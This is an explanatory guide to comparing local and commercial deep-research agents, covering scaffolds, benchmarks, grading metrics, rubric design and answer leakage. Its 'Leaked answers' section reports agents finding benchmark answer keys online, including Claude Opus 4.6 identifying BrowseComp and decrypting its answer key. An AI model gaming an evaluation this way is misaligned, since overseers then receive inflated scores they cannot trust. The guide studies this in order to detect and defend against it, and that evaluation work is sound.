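# Evaluating Deep-Research Agents Against Commercial Products: Methods and Pitfalls

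## What deep-research agents do and what a comparison must settle

A deep-research agent takes a question, searches the web over many steps, reads the pages it finds and writes a report with citations. A large language model chooses each step. Xu and Peng (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research*, date the first such product to Google's release in December 2024. OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025 and Anthropic in April.

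Many people also run their own agents. A *local system* is an agent whose code, and often whose model, the tester runs and can inspect. A *commercial product* is an agent sold as a service, with a model, a search index and prompts that the buyer can't fully see or hold constant. Anyone can check whether a local system does as well as a product on a question with a one-word answer. But the developer guide to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* lists market analysis, due diligence and literature reviews as typical uses. Those produce long reports full of separate facts, and two such reports can both be accurate while covering different parts of the subject.

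### One run, step by step

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the core loop of deep-research agents with three actions. *Search* sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets. *Fetch* opens one address and returns its text. *Stop* ends the gathering. Before each action, the model receives the question and the record of everything so far. After the stop, it writes the report from the pages it has collected.

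Working agents do more than this. *MuninAI* (2026) presents an agent that small research groups can host themselves. It first splits the question into sub-questions and stores the plan as a data structure that the code can look up later. It then retrieves about 100 candidate sources and selects 25 to 30 to read in full. If it discards the only paper that holds the answer, the answer never reaches the report and nobody notices. To reduce this risk, the agent can also keep a doubtful paper based on its abstract alone, and each citation records whether the agent read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. The agent then writes an outline from its notes, followed by the sections.

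What the agent reads should change what it looks for next. *DAGent* (2026), another agent design, prompts the model to keep a running "fact sheet" of figures, dates and sources, and to try other keywords when a search fails. Before stopping, the model must go through a checklist it wrote at the start and return to searching if any item lacks good evidence.

An agent's decision about when to stop searching matters. If a question needs many facts, an agent that stops early misses every fact it has not yet looked for. Yu and colleagues ran two models in the same agent code, with the same two tools, on the multi-step search questions in XBench-DS. A GPT-5 grader then labelled what went wrong, and found premature stopping in 75 of 100 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and in one of 100 by MiroThinker-30B, a model with downloadable weights. GPT-5-mini got 41% of the answers right and MiroThinker got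 73%.

Runs are long. MiroThinker averaged 42 to 62 steps per task, depending on the question set. Google estimates that its standard agent makes about 80 searches for a typical task and that the larger version, Deep Research Max, makes up to 160. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is an hour.

### The parts of a system and who controls them

According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI research tools, these agents increasingly converge on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. The differences lie in the parts that carry it out:

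- The **model** reads, writes and chooses actions.
- The **scaffold** is the code around the model: its prompts, its memory, the tools it may call and the rule for stopping.
- The **search tool** turns a query into a list of results.
- The **page reader** turns a web address into text.

The page reader often fails but gets little attention. When Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker on BrowseComp, a set of hard browsing questions, websites' anti-bot defences blocked 392 of 4,666 steps, about 8%.

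A deep-research product can combine parts from different companies. In February 2026, Perplexity moved its Deep Research product onto Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and combined the model with its own search engine, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration*. A test of that product therefore measures the combined system, not Claude alone.

| Part | Local system | Commercial product |
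|---|---|---|
| Model | The evaluator chooses it and, with downloaded weights, can keep it unchanged | The vendor chooses it and can replace it under the same product name |
| Scaffold | The evaluator can read and edit every prompt, budget and stopping rule | The user can often edit the research plan, but not the code or hidden prompts |
| Search tool | The evaluator picks a search service or a stored set of pages | The vendor supplies it; some products let the user restrict it |
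| Page reader | The evaluator can log every page that failed to open | The user sees the sources and some record of progress |

The situation in the right-hand column has improved. Users of OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* can edit the plan, limit the search to named websites, interrupt a run and read an activity history afterwards. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced that developers could turn off web access, so that Google's agent searches only the documents they supply. However, Google's agent does not support structured output (a fixed machine-readable format), so an evaluator has to extract the facts from prose.

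A local system doesn't give full control either. Most open agents rent a search service from another company, and Chen, Faria and colleagues point out in *DR Tulu 2* that developers can't control the service's cost, rate limits or behaviour. Two runs of the same local agent a month apart may get different search results.

### Better model, better scaffold or better system?

"Which agent is better?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own experiment.

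To find the better **model**, an evaluator varies only the model and keeps the scaffold, search tool and budget fixed. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models this way, all searching the same stored copy of Wikipedia. It scored each report on how much of a hidden list of relevant relationships it covered, with credit for breadth and depth. Scores ran from 32.00% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 47.94% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. DeepSeek's V4 Flash (42.63%) beat the company's V4 Pro (39.22%), which suggests that the ranking may hold only for that scaffold and budget.

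A comparison can identify the better **scaffold** only if the model and the search tool stay fixed. Yu and colleagues compared two research scaffolds on 100 report-writing tasks. Reports from open-deep-research drifted from the user's goal in 51 cases, compared with 7 for step-deep-research, but step-deep-research produced unsupported content in 80 cases, compared with 25 for open-deep-research. Yu and colleagues present these as differences between scaffolds, but one scaffold ran on GPT-5 and the other on Step-3.5-Flash, so the models could explain the differences just as well.

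In DRBench Pro, Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.94% in the local scaffold and 36.53% with its provider's own web search. The search tool changed along with the scaffold, so the 11-point difference doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. Some of the gain probably comes from searching Wikipedia, which the local version did and which is also where Huang and colleagues got the hidden list.

To find which **complete system** is better for a user, the evaluator gives both systems the same questions, runs each as its owner would, and counts cost as part of the result. This comparison does not show which component made the winner better, but a buyer may not care. Google estimates $1 to $3 per task for its standard agent and $3 to $7 for Max. Chen and colleagues plot open agents on a scale that ends at 25 cents per question. The tasks differ, so these figures don't give a reliable cost ratio, but the gap is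 wide enough to ask what a local system could do with the product's budget, for instance by running several times and merging the results.

The user's time matters too. For TWiT.tv's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026), presenter Mikah Sargent gave one question to the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, and compared how long each took, what it missed and how much cleanup its report needed. Sargent also put the question to ChatGPT with ordinary web search, as a control. More evaluators should include this control, because a local system could beat a deep-research product and still do worse than a chatbot with ordinary search. In the DRBench Pro results, Claude Opus 5 with ordinary built-in search covered 57.04%, while the best of three dedicated research products, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, covered 49.45%.

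### Systems current in late 2026

Those four research modes are the main consumer products. *TaxoBench* (2026) also tested products from ByteDance, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba through their own interfaces, and *SearchArt* (2026) adds Kimi-Researcher.

Test results for a commercial deep-research product need a date, because the product can keep its name while the models behind it change. OpenAI's Deep Research ran on o3 and o4-mini until February 2026, when it moved to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. OpenAI now promises only "the latest models", with older ones as an option. Perplexity has since moved its product into a system that passes subtasks to more than 20 models, gmagazine reported. The o3 Deep Research model is due to retire on December 26, 2026, according to Forkast, and published scores for it will then describe a model that is no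 longer available.

Chen and colleagues' DR-Tulu2-4B is a strong recent open agent. It has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) yet averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks, against 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent and about a point more for a general model nearly 100 times its size. Other open agents include Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, MiroThinker and the 2- to 35-billion-parameter models in *QUEST* (2026). *QUEST* treats finding facts, synthesising a report and grounding its citations as separate abilities. An agent can be good at one and poor at another, and a question with many facts tests all three together.

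### An information-dense question

An *information-dense question* is one whose good answer contains many separately checkable facts from several sources. Here is an invented example: "How did the Marrow Bay desalination plant come to be built, what did it cost, and how has it performed?" Suppose that a complete answer needs these ten facts:

1. The regional council approved the plant in March 2014.
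2. The company Oster Hydro built it.
3. It removes salt by reverse osmosis.
4. The approved budget was 310 million euros.
5. The final cost was 425 million euros.
6. The plant opened in June 2019.
7. Its design capacity is 120,000 cubic metres of water a day.
8. Its average output in 2024 was 71,000 cubic metres a day.
9. In 2021 a court fined the operator 2.4 million euros for discharging brine.
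10. In 2025 the council voted against building a second unit.

No single page has all ten. The council's minutes cover the approval, the budget and the 2025 vote, but the fine appears only in a court judgment. The sources also conflict. Oster Hydro's press release gives a cost of 398 million euros because it leaves out the pipeline to the city, while the regional auditor gives 425 million.

A program can check a short answer by comparing strings of characters. On a report about Marrow Bay, this method can reject correct statements and accept wrong ones. "The plant went 115 million euros over its budget of 310 million" implies the final cost without containing "425", and "it ran at 59% of its capacity of 120,000 cubic metres a day in 2024" implies the output without containing "71,000". "Oster Hydro kept the cost well below 425 million euros" contains the right string but is wrong.

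Looser measures of overlap with a reference answer are also unreliable for scoring reports. BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a report shares with the reference, so a report that copied the reference with one wrong digit would score almost full marks, and a correct paraphrase would score badly. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, note that such measures capture only limited aspects of quality.

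### Graders and what they receive

Reports have to be read for meaning, which people do slowly, so most evaluators use another language model, the *grader* (also called "LLM-as-a-judge"). Chen, Dong and colleagues distinguish three formats. In *pointwise* grading, the grader scores one report alone. In *pairwise* grading, it picks the better of two, and in *listwise* grading, it ranks several. Scores and rankings can both be converted into preferences between pairs, which makes the formats comparable. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because a preference for report A over report B doesn't show whether both are poor.

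The grader may receive only the question and the report, or also a *rubric*, a *reference answer* or both. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. For Marrow Bay, it could be the ten facts, each judged satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Small grading choices affect scores. Huang and colleagues count "partly satisfied" as zero, so under their rule a report that dated the opening to "summer 2019" might get no credit for fact 6.

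A reference answer is a model report, perhaps written by an expert, that the grader compares with the agent's report. Huang and colleagues warn that one reference rarely captures all the relevant knowledge. If an agent finds the cost per litre of the plant's water but the reference omits it, the grader may treat a useful fact as padding. Graders also make mistakes and have biases, so evaluators need ways to measure agreement as well as quality.

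### Scores and agreement

Suppose an agent's report makes 12 factual claims, and 7 of them match facts on the Marrow Bay list.

- **Precision** is the share of returned items that are right: 7 of 12, or 58%. This counts a true claim that is missing from the list as an error, which may be unfair to a long report.
- **Recall** is the share of required items that the report returned: 7 of 10, or 70%.
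- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 64%. It stays low if either one is low, so an agent can't get a high F1 by listing everything it finds or by stating only the one fact it is sure of.

Now suppose a grader and a human expert each check ten reports against the ten facts, which gives 100 verdicts of "present" or "absent".

- **Percentage agreement** is the share of verdicts on which they match. Say it is 86%.
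- **Cohen's kappa** corrects that figure for luck. If each of them marks 80% of facts as present, they would agree 68% of the time by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be: (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.56. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.
- **Kendall's tau** compares two rankings. It takes every pair of systems, subtracts the number of pairs that the rankings order differently from the number they order alike, and divides by the total. With four systems there are six pairs, so a single reversal gives (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties.

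## Questions with known answers

The most direct way to test an agent is to ask it questions whose answers the evaluator already knows. The grader only has to compare the agent's answer with an answer key, so writing style should not affect the score. The hard part is writing questions that take real research to answer but have answers anyone can check quickly.

### One hard-to-find answer

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions of this kind. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote them to be hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. OpenAI's researchers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research couldn't solve them.

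One such question, about the Marrow Bay plant, could be: "Which company built the desalination plant that opened in 2019, went 115 million euros over budget, and whose operator a court fined over brine two years later?" Confirming the answer, Oster Hydro, means reading a few pages, but finding it might mean looking through dozens of plants.

Agents now score very high on BrowseComp. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a score of 83.73% for the model working alone. A June table from R&D World (2026) listed 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 as a single agent, 93.3% for a team of agents, and 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 90.8% for the newer Claude Opus 5 in "agentic search", which is probably the same benchmark. With scores this high, BrowseComp can't distinguish well between leading products, though it can still expose a weak local system.

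Scores reported for the same benchmark aren't always comparable. *BrowseMaster* (2025) tested its agent on 200 randomly chosen BrowseComp questions to save on search costs, and graded the answers with a model called xVerify-9B. Other researchers have used as few as 60 questions. An evaluator comparing a local system's score with a published one needs to use the same questions and grader.

### Complete sets of answers

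The answer key for an information-dense question has to list many items. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions in 17 fields, each with either a single item or a complete set as its answer. One question asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The agent has to build the list itself, without being told when it is complete.

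To check the answer key, three reviewers researched the questions without seeing it. When a reviewer's answer differed from the key, the team worked out whether the error was in the key, the reviewer's answer or the question. The team dropped ambiguous questions.

Set answers call for precision, recall and F1. Suppose that 12 correct items exist and an agent returns 15 items, of which 9 are right:

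- Precision is 9/15, or 0.60.
- Recall is 9/12, or 0.75.
- F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

Recall alone would reward padding. If the agent adds 35 more guesses and three of them are right, its list has 50 items, including all 12 correct ones. Recall rises to 1.00, but the user now has to sort through 50 items to find 12. Precision falls to 0.24 and F1 to 0.39. If the agent instead removes the six wrong items from its original list, recall stays at 0.75 and F1 rises to 0.86.

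Gupta and colleagues calculate F1 for each question and average the scores, so a question with one answer counts as much as a question with 40. They also sort responses into four categories: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct (some items are missing) and correct with extraneous answers (every item plus some wrong ones). On a single-answer question, an agent that hedges, such as by giving the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney", gets no credit.

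Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, ran the published comparison, and Google's Gemini Deep Research agent came first with an F1 of 81.9. GPT-5 Pro scored 79.0 and o3 Deep Research scored 66.5. The Gemini agent's answers were fully correct on only 66% of questions. It missed some items on about 14%, found every item but added wrong ones on 10%, and found no correct items on the remaining 10%.

Anthropic later reported an F1 of 91.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 as a single agent and 92.5 for a team of agents. It ran Claude in its own scaffold, giving the single agent up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), but took the Gemini and GPT scores from Kaggle. The previous Claude Opus had scored 40.2 in Kaggle's runs. Some of the 51-point rise probably comes from the scaffold and the token budget rather than the model.

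*WideSearch* has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that each require collecting many facts into a table. Under the strict rule, an answer counts as correct only when every row and cell matches the reference (OpenRouter, 2026). OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, also reports item F1, which gives partial credit.

A complete answer key gets harder to write as the lists of answers grow. Perplexity's WANDR, a set of 500 tasks that require wide searches and a lot of evidence, has no key. According to MarkTechPost's *Perplexity AI Releases WANDR*, the grader opens the pages the agent cited and checks the evidence there. This avoids relying on a stored list that can go out of date. But without a list, the grader can reject unsupported records more easily than it can tell how many the agent missed, so recall is less certain. Perplexity's own system ranks first,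 which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expected answer | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | One short answer | 93.3% correct, Claude Mythos 5 with several agents (June 2026) |
| DeepSearchQA | 900 | One item or a complete set | F1 of 92.5, Claude Opus 4.6 with several agents (February 2026) |
| WideSearch | 200 | A complete table | Item F1 of 84.0, GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search (August 2026) |
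| WANDR | 500 | Records with evidence, no stored key | "Soft" F1 of 0.363 and "hard" F1 of 0.133, Perplexity's Search as Code (at release) |

### Deciding whether two answers match

Gupta and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. They give it the question, the key and the agent's response, and tell it to accept different wording. For each item in the key, it returns "true" or "false", and it lists any "excessive answers" that aren't in the key. If the key is Belgium and France and the agent answers Belgium, France and Italy, the grader should mark the first two as true and list Italy as excessive, which gives a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.67.

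Units can cause errors. Marrow Bay's capacity of 120,000 cubic metres a day equals 120 megalitres, or about 31.7 million US gallons. The grader has to do the conversion and then decide whether "32 million gallons" is close enough. That answer is also ambiguous, because an imperial gallon is about a fifth larger than a US gallon. The DeepSearchQA grading prompt has no rule for units or rounding. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by naming the unit in the question and writing the acceptable range into the key.

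Aliases can lead to errors by both the grader and the agent. A grader that treats Burma and Myanmar as different countries may reject a correct answer. An agent that lists both names has returned the same country twice, and the grader may count the second name as wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that agents commonly failed to merge such duplicates, which lowered their precision.

Graders sometimes score a refusal as an answer. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs for problems. In one benchmark, AssistantBench, agents are supposed to return a blank if they can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and set a field to "false". Some agents therefore explained why they couldn't answer, and the benchmark graded the explanation as an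 attempt.

A key can also become wrong over time. Gupta and colleagues tied their questions to dates or fixed sources to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that websites change and that someone has to review the keys periodically. If the World Bank revised a country's 2023 life expectancy from 74.9 to 75.1 years, the country would belong on the list in the earlier example, and an agent that included it would lose marks under the old key.

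The answer key may also have been incomplete from the start. A question writer who begins with one answer and adds clues may not realise that another answer fits them too. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer benchmark, had several models propose alternative answers to each question, had people check whether any alternative met every condition, and removed questions with more than one valid answer. Evaluators with less money can at least check questions where a local agent and a commercial product give the same "wrong" answer.

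### Answers from memory

An agent doesn't need to search for a fact that its model learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* tested models on BrowseComp questions with all tools switched off, allowing four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right on at least one attempt, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4%. With search, their scores were close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, even though search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

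The team then used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a stored collection of pages, and removed every page that supported the right answer. Agents could still search, but they got 6.2% right on average, compared with 26.1% with no tools. The team concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, but a careful researcher might also drop a guess after repeated searches found no support for it. The logs support the team's conclusion more directly, since for every model, more than half of the search queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

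Each of LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the team built the benchmark. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of models changed. Human searchers needed similar effort on both benchmarks, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop.

A local agent with a small model may search as well as a commercial product and still lose on BrowseComp, because the product's larger model can answer more questions without searching. Evaluators should also run each system without search wherever they can and report that score.

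### Leaked answers

An agent with web access may also find the benchmark itself, because researchers share test questions on dataset-hosting sites such as HuggingFace, and search engines index them.

In the AssistantBench logs, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across an official answer on HuggingFace or in a research paper. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for the eatery closest to a Connecticut park among those still open at 11pm on Wednesdays. It found a dataset containing the exact question and the answer, McDonald's. It noted that the dataset appeared to be a benchmark for AI systems, then searched for McDonald's opening hours to confirm the answer. In another case, GPT-4.1 found an answer in a summary of a paper but decided not to use it, so a log showing that an agent saw the answer doesn't prove that the agent copied it.

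Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured the problem on six medical benchmarks, mostly with Tongyi DeepResearch. They separate three levels of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include sites that host or copy benchmarks.
- **Question context:** a retrieved page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but no answer.
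- **Explicit answer:** the retrieved content contains both the question and its answer.

Only the last of these consistently helped. The agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and to about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Agents that saw an answer usually adopted it. On MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, 8% of the agent's provisional answers were right just before it retrieved the answer, and 90% were right one step later.

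The effect on total scores was much smaller. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The agent scored 24.8% on all the questions and 20.8% on those where no benchmark-related site turned up. But the detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149, which could account for at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, leaving out every question with a detected answer leak would lower the score from 87% to about 85%.

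An agent can also find many leaked answers but benefit little from them. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Leaks are a bigger threat on benchmarks like BrowseComp, whose writers chose questions that models couldn't answer.

BrowseComp has had leaks too. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, the model identified the test and decrypted the answer key. Encryption keeps answers out of ordinary search results, but it may not stop an agent that can run code.

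Anthropic corrected its scores in March 2026 after improving its detection of cheating. In the single-agent run, the new check flagged three solutions that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, it flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both corrections are small, but they cover only the leaks that Anthropic's software could detect.

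### Defences and their limits

**Private questions** have no published answer key for the agent to find. Wang and colleagues recommend them, along with registration and limited access for shared datasets. However, outsiders can't check private questions for errors, and testing a commercial product on them gives the vendor a copy. Fresh questions have a similar problem. LiveBrowseComp is available on HuggingFace, so its facts may enter the training data of later models.

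**Blocklists** stop the search tool and the page reader from opening known sources of leaks. Anthropic used one for Humanity's Last Exam. A blocklist can't cover a leak that nobody has noticed, and many medical answers appear on exam-preparation sites and forums rather than in official datasets. A blocklist can also exclude useful sources. Valyu, a research product that appears to rely on curated sources, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the medical database PubMed. Blocking PubMed would prevent those leaks but also remove a source that any medical researcher would use.

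Log review can catch what a blocklist misses. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and people then checked the ones it flagged. A better version of the pipeline later found three more cases. On one medical benchmark, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the answer leaks that human annotators had identified, with no false alarms. Marking an answer wrong after a confirmed leak is simple but may be too harsh, as Anthropic's eight repeat successes suggest. Rerunning the question with the leaking page blocked is fairer.

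The owner of a local agent can inspect every query and page in its logs, but for the commercial agents, Wang and colleagues could see only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited addresses. An evaluator who penalises every visible leak will therefore tend to penalise the local system more. It would be fairer to score both systems using only the kind of evidence available for both, and to report the local agent's additional leaks separately. A fixed collection of pages avoids most of this problem, but only for systems that can work with one.

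### From finding facts to writing a report

A high score on fresh questions, with no sign of leaks, is good evidence that an agent can follow clues from page to page. If each answer is a set of items, a high score also suggests that the agent can tell when to keep searching. It is weaker evidence that the agent's method is sound. Gupta and colleagues, for example, score only the final answer and acknowledge that a lucky guess can earn full marks.

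The failures can be more useful to someone improving a local system. On a DeepSearchQA question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, couldn't open it and stopped. Gemini's agent met the same obstacle, tried other sources and got part of the answer. A developer whose local agent stopped at that point could give it a tool for reading spreadsheets.

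Questions with answer keys also specify what the agent should look for. "How much did the court fine the operator of Marrow Bay?" tests whether it can find the figure of 2.4 million euros, while "How has the plant performed?" requires it to work out that the fine belongs in the answer. Huang and colleagues used the second kind of question in DRBench Pro, instructing the model that drafted the questions not to list the facts on the hidden rubric. Claude Opus 5, which scored 90.8% in agentic search, covered 57% of the expected knowledge on DRBench Pro. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, and a good report might leave out some facts on the rubric, but high scores on closed questions don't guarantee thorough reports on open ones.

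An answer key also doesn't test how the agent handles conflicting facts. For Marrow Bay's final cost, "425 million euros" earns full marks, but a reader deciding whether to fund a second plant would also want to know why the builder's figure is lower. An agent could get every item on the list right without explaining the difference in its report.

Answer-key tests are most useful as a quick first filter. A local agent that finds half as many correct items as a commercial product will probably write less thorough reports too. If the two systems tie, the evaluator still has to compare their reports.

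## Reports graded against a rubric

Benchmarks that grade reports against a rubric usually produce a score out of 100, but the same score can mean very different things depending on who wrote the criteria and how the benchmark combines the verdicts on each criterion.

### RACE: scoring against a reference report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, collected 100 research tasks from experienced practitioners in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Their grading method, RACE, has five steps:

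1. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights.
2. For each of these four dimensions, the grader writes criteria for this particular task and gives them weights that add up to 1.
3. The grader reads the agent's report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
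4. A program applies the weights, which gives one total for the agent's report (T) and one for the reference (R).
5. The final score is T / (T + R), which Du and colleagues multiply by 100.

The grader writes the criteria from the task alone, without doing research. For Marrow Bay, a criterion might be "covers the plant's construction, cost and performance", without the final cost of 425 million euros. If a report repeated the builder's figure of 398 million, the grader might miss the error, especially if the reference had made the same mistake.

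The formula compresses scores into a narrow range. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a report that also gets 8 scores 8/16, or 50. A perfect report scores 10/18, or 55.6, and a report half as good as the reference scores 4/12, or 33.3. Almost every competent report will therefore score between about 33 and 56.

Small gaps in RACE scores can correspond to larger differences in quality. Dividing a score by 100 minus the score gives T/R, the report's total as a share of the reference's. Gemini Deep Research's score of 48.88 converts to about 96% of the reference's total, OpenAI Deep Research's 46.98 to about 89%, and Perplexity's 42.25 to about 73%. These percentages are approximate because the published scores are averages over many tasks. Near a score of 50, one RACE point equals about 4% of the reference's total, so a local system that trails by three points is behind by about 12% of that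 total.

Du and colleagues added the reference because the grader tended to score every report highly when it saw only one at a time. The grader's preferences between pairs of reports matched those of human experts 71% of the time with the full method, 67% without the reference, and 68% with the same criteria for every task.

However, the references came from Gemini Deep Research, so a Gemini model graded every report against a Gemini report, and Gemini's product came first. A score near 50 is about what one would expect when a product's reports are compared with its own earlier ones. The bigger concern is that a rival could lose points for covering a subject differently from Gemini. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about circularity.

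The references are also old. Du and colleagues collected them in April 2025, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that still used them in September 2026. Fixed references make scores from different dates easier to compare, provided the grader also stays the same. But references from April 2025 can't include anything that happened later, so they are a poor guide to what a current report should cover.

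### DRACO: fixed criteria written with experts

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a fixed rubric for each of the 100 tasks in *DRACO*, Perplexity's benchmark, and published the rubrics with the tasks. The benchmark has no reference reports.

The tasks began as 1,000 English queries that people sent to Perplexity Deep Research in September and October 2025. Zhong and colleagues wanted difficult queries, so they sampled from those that had received a thumbs-down or other negative feedback. A language model removed personal details and made the queries more specific. For example, a query about the size of the industrial automation market became a four-part request about Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with named companies to investigate and preferred sources. The model then filtered out queries that were too subjective, too broad or too easy. Zhong and colleagues drew the final 100 from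 the rest, in proportions that match how people use the product.

More specific queries help graders agree on what a good answer contains, but they also reveal much of what the agent should cover, as questions with an answer key do.

Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the rubrics. For each task, one expert drafted a rubric with help from a language model, usually in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert reviewed it. Perplexity's own agent then attempted the task. If it scored above 90%, the task went back to the first expert, because either the task or the rubric was too easy. This happened to about 45% of the tasks. An in-house expert and an AI specialist did the final review and sent back about 10% of the rubrics.

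The finished rubrics have 3,934 criteria, or about 39 per task. About half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Most describe something a report should contain, but 415 describe errors and have negative weights. These weights typically range from −10 to −25 outside medicine, but dangerous medical advice can have a weight of −500.

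The grader marks each criterion MET or UNMET. For a negative criterion, MET means that the report made the error. DRACO turns the verdicts into two scores:

- **Normalised score** = the sum of the weights of all MET criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the result is below 0% it becomes 0%, and if it is above 100% it becomes 100%.
- **Pass rate** = the number of positive criteria MET plus the number of negative criteria UNMET, divided by the number of criteria.

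Here is how a Marrow Bay report might score on a rubric with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Contribution | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the final cost as 425 million euros | +10 | MET | +10 | Yes |
| Gives the average output in 2024 as 71,000 cubic metres a day | +10 | MET | +10 | Yes |
| Explains why the builder's cost figure is lower | +5 | UNMET | 0 | No |
| States that no court has penalised the operator | −25 | MET | −25 | No |

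The contributions add up to −5 and the positive weights to 25. Dividing the first by the second gives −20%, so the normalised score is 0%. The pass rate is 2/4, or 50%. If the report had left out the false statement about the court, its normalised score would have been 80% and its pass rate 75%.

Neither number is enough alone. This report and a blank page would both get a normalised score of 0%. The pass rate counts a serious falsehood as no worse than a missing detail, and a blank page would pass 25% of the criteria by avoiding the error. On the real DRACO rubrics, a blank page would pass roughly 11% of the criteria. A real rubric has about 35 positive criteria, so one −25 penalty would usually remove only part of the score.

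Perplexity came first on both measures:

| System | Normalised score | Pass rate | Factual accuracy | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 59.8% | 63.1% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 62.7% | 54.9% | 87.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 56.9% | 51.4% | 63.2% |
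| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 48.0% | 39.7% | 58.1% |

The last two columns are normalised scores for individual parts of the rubric. Gemini almost matched Perplexity on presentation but trailed it by 13 points on factual accuracy, so a reader who judged the reports by polish might have seen little difference.

### When a vendor wins its own test

Perplexity built the test, ran it and won. That alone doesn't make the result wrong, and parts of the design worked against Perplexity.

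The 90% rule is the clearest handicap, because Zhong and colleagues applied it only to Perplexity's agent. If two equally good agents each do very well on a different set of tasks, and the experts make only the first agent's set harder, its average will fall further than the second agent's.

Choosing queries on which Perplexity had received negative feedback may have been only a small handicap for it. The complaints date from September and October 2025, before Perplexity moved the product to Claude Opus 4.5, so the agent that won was not the one that had disappointed those users.

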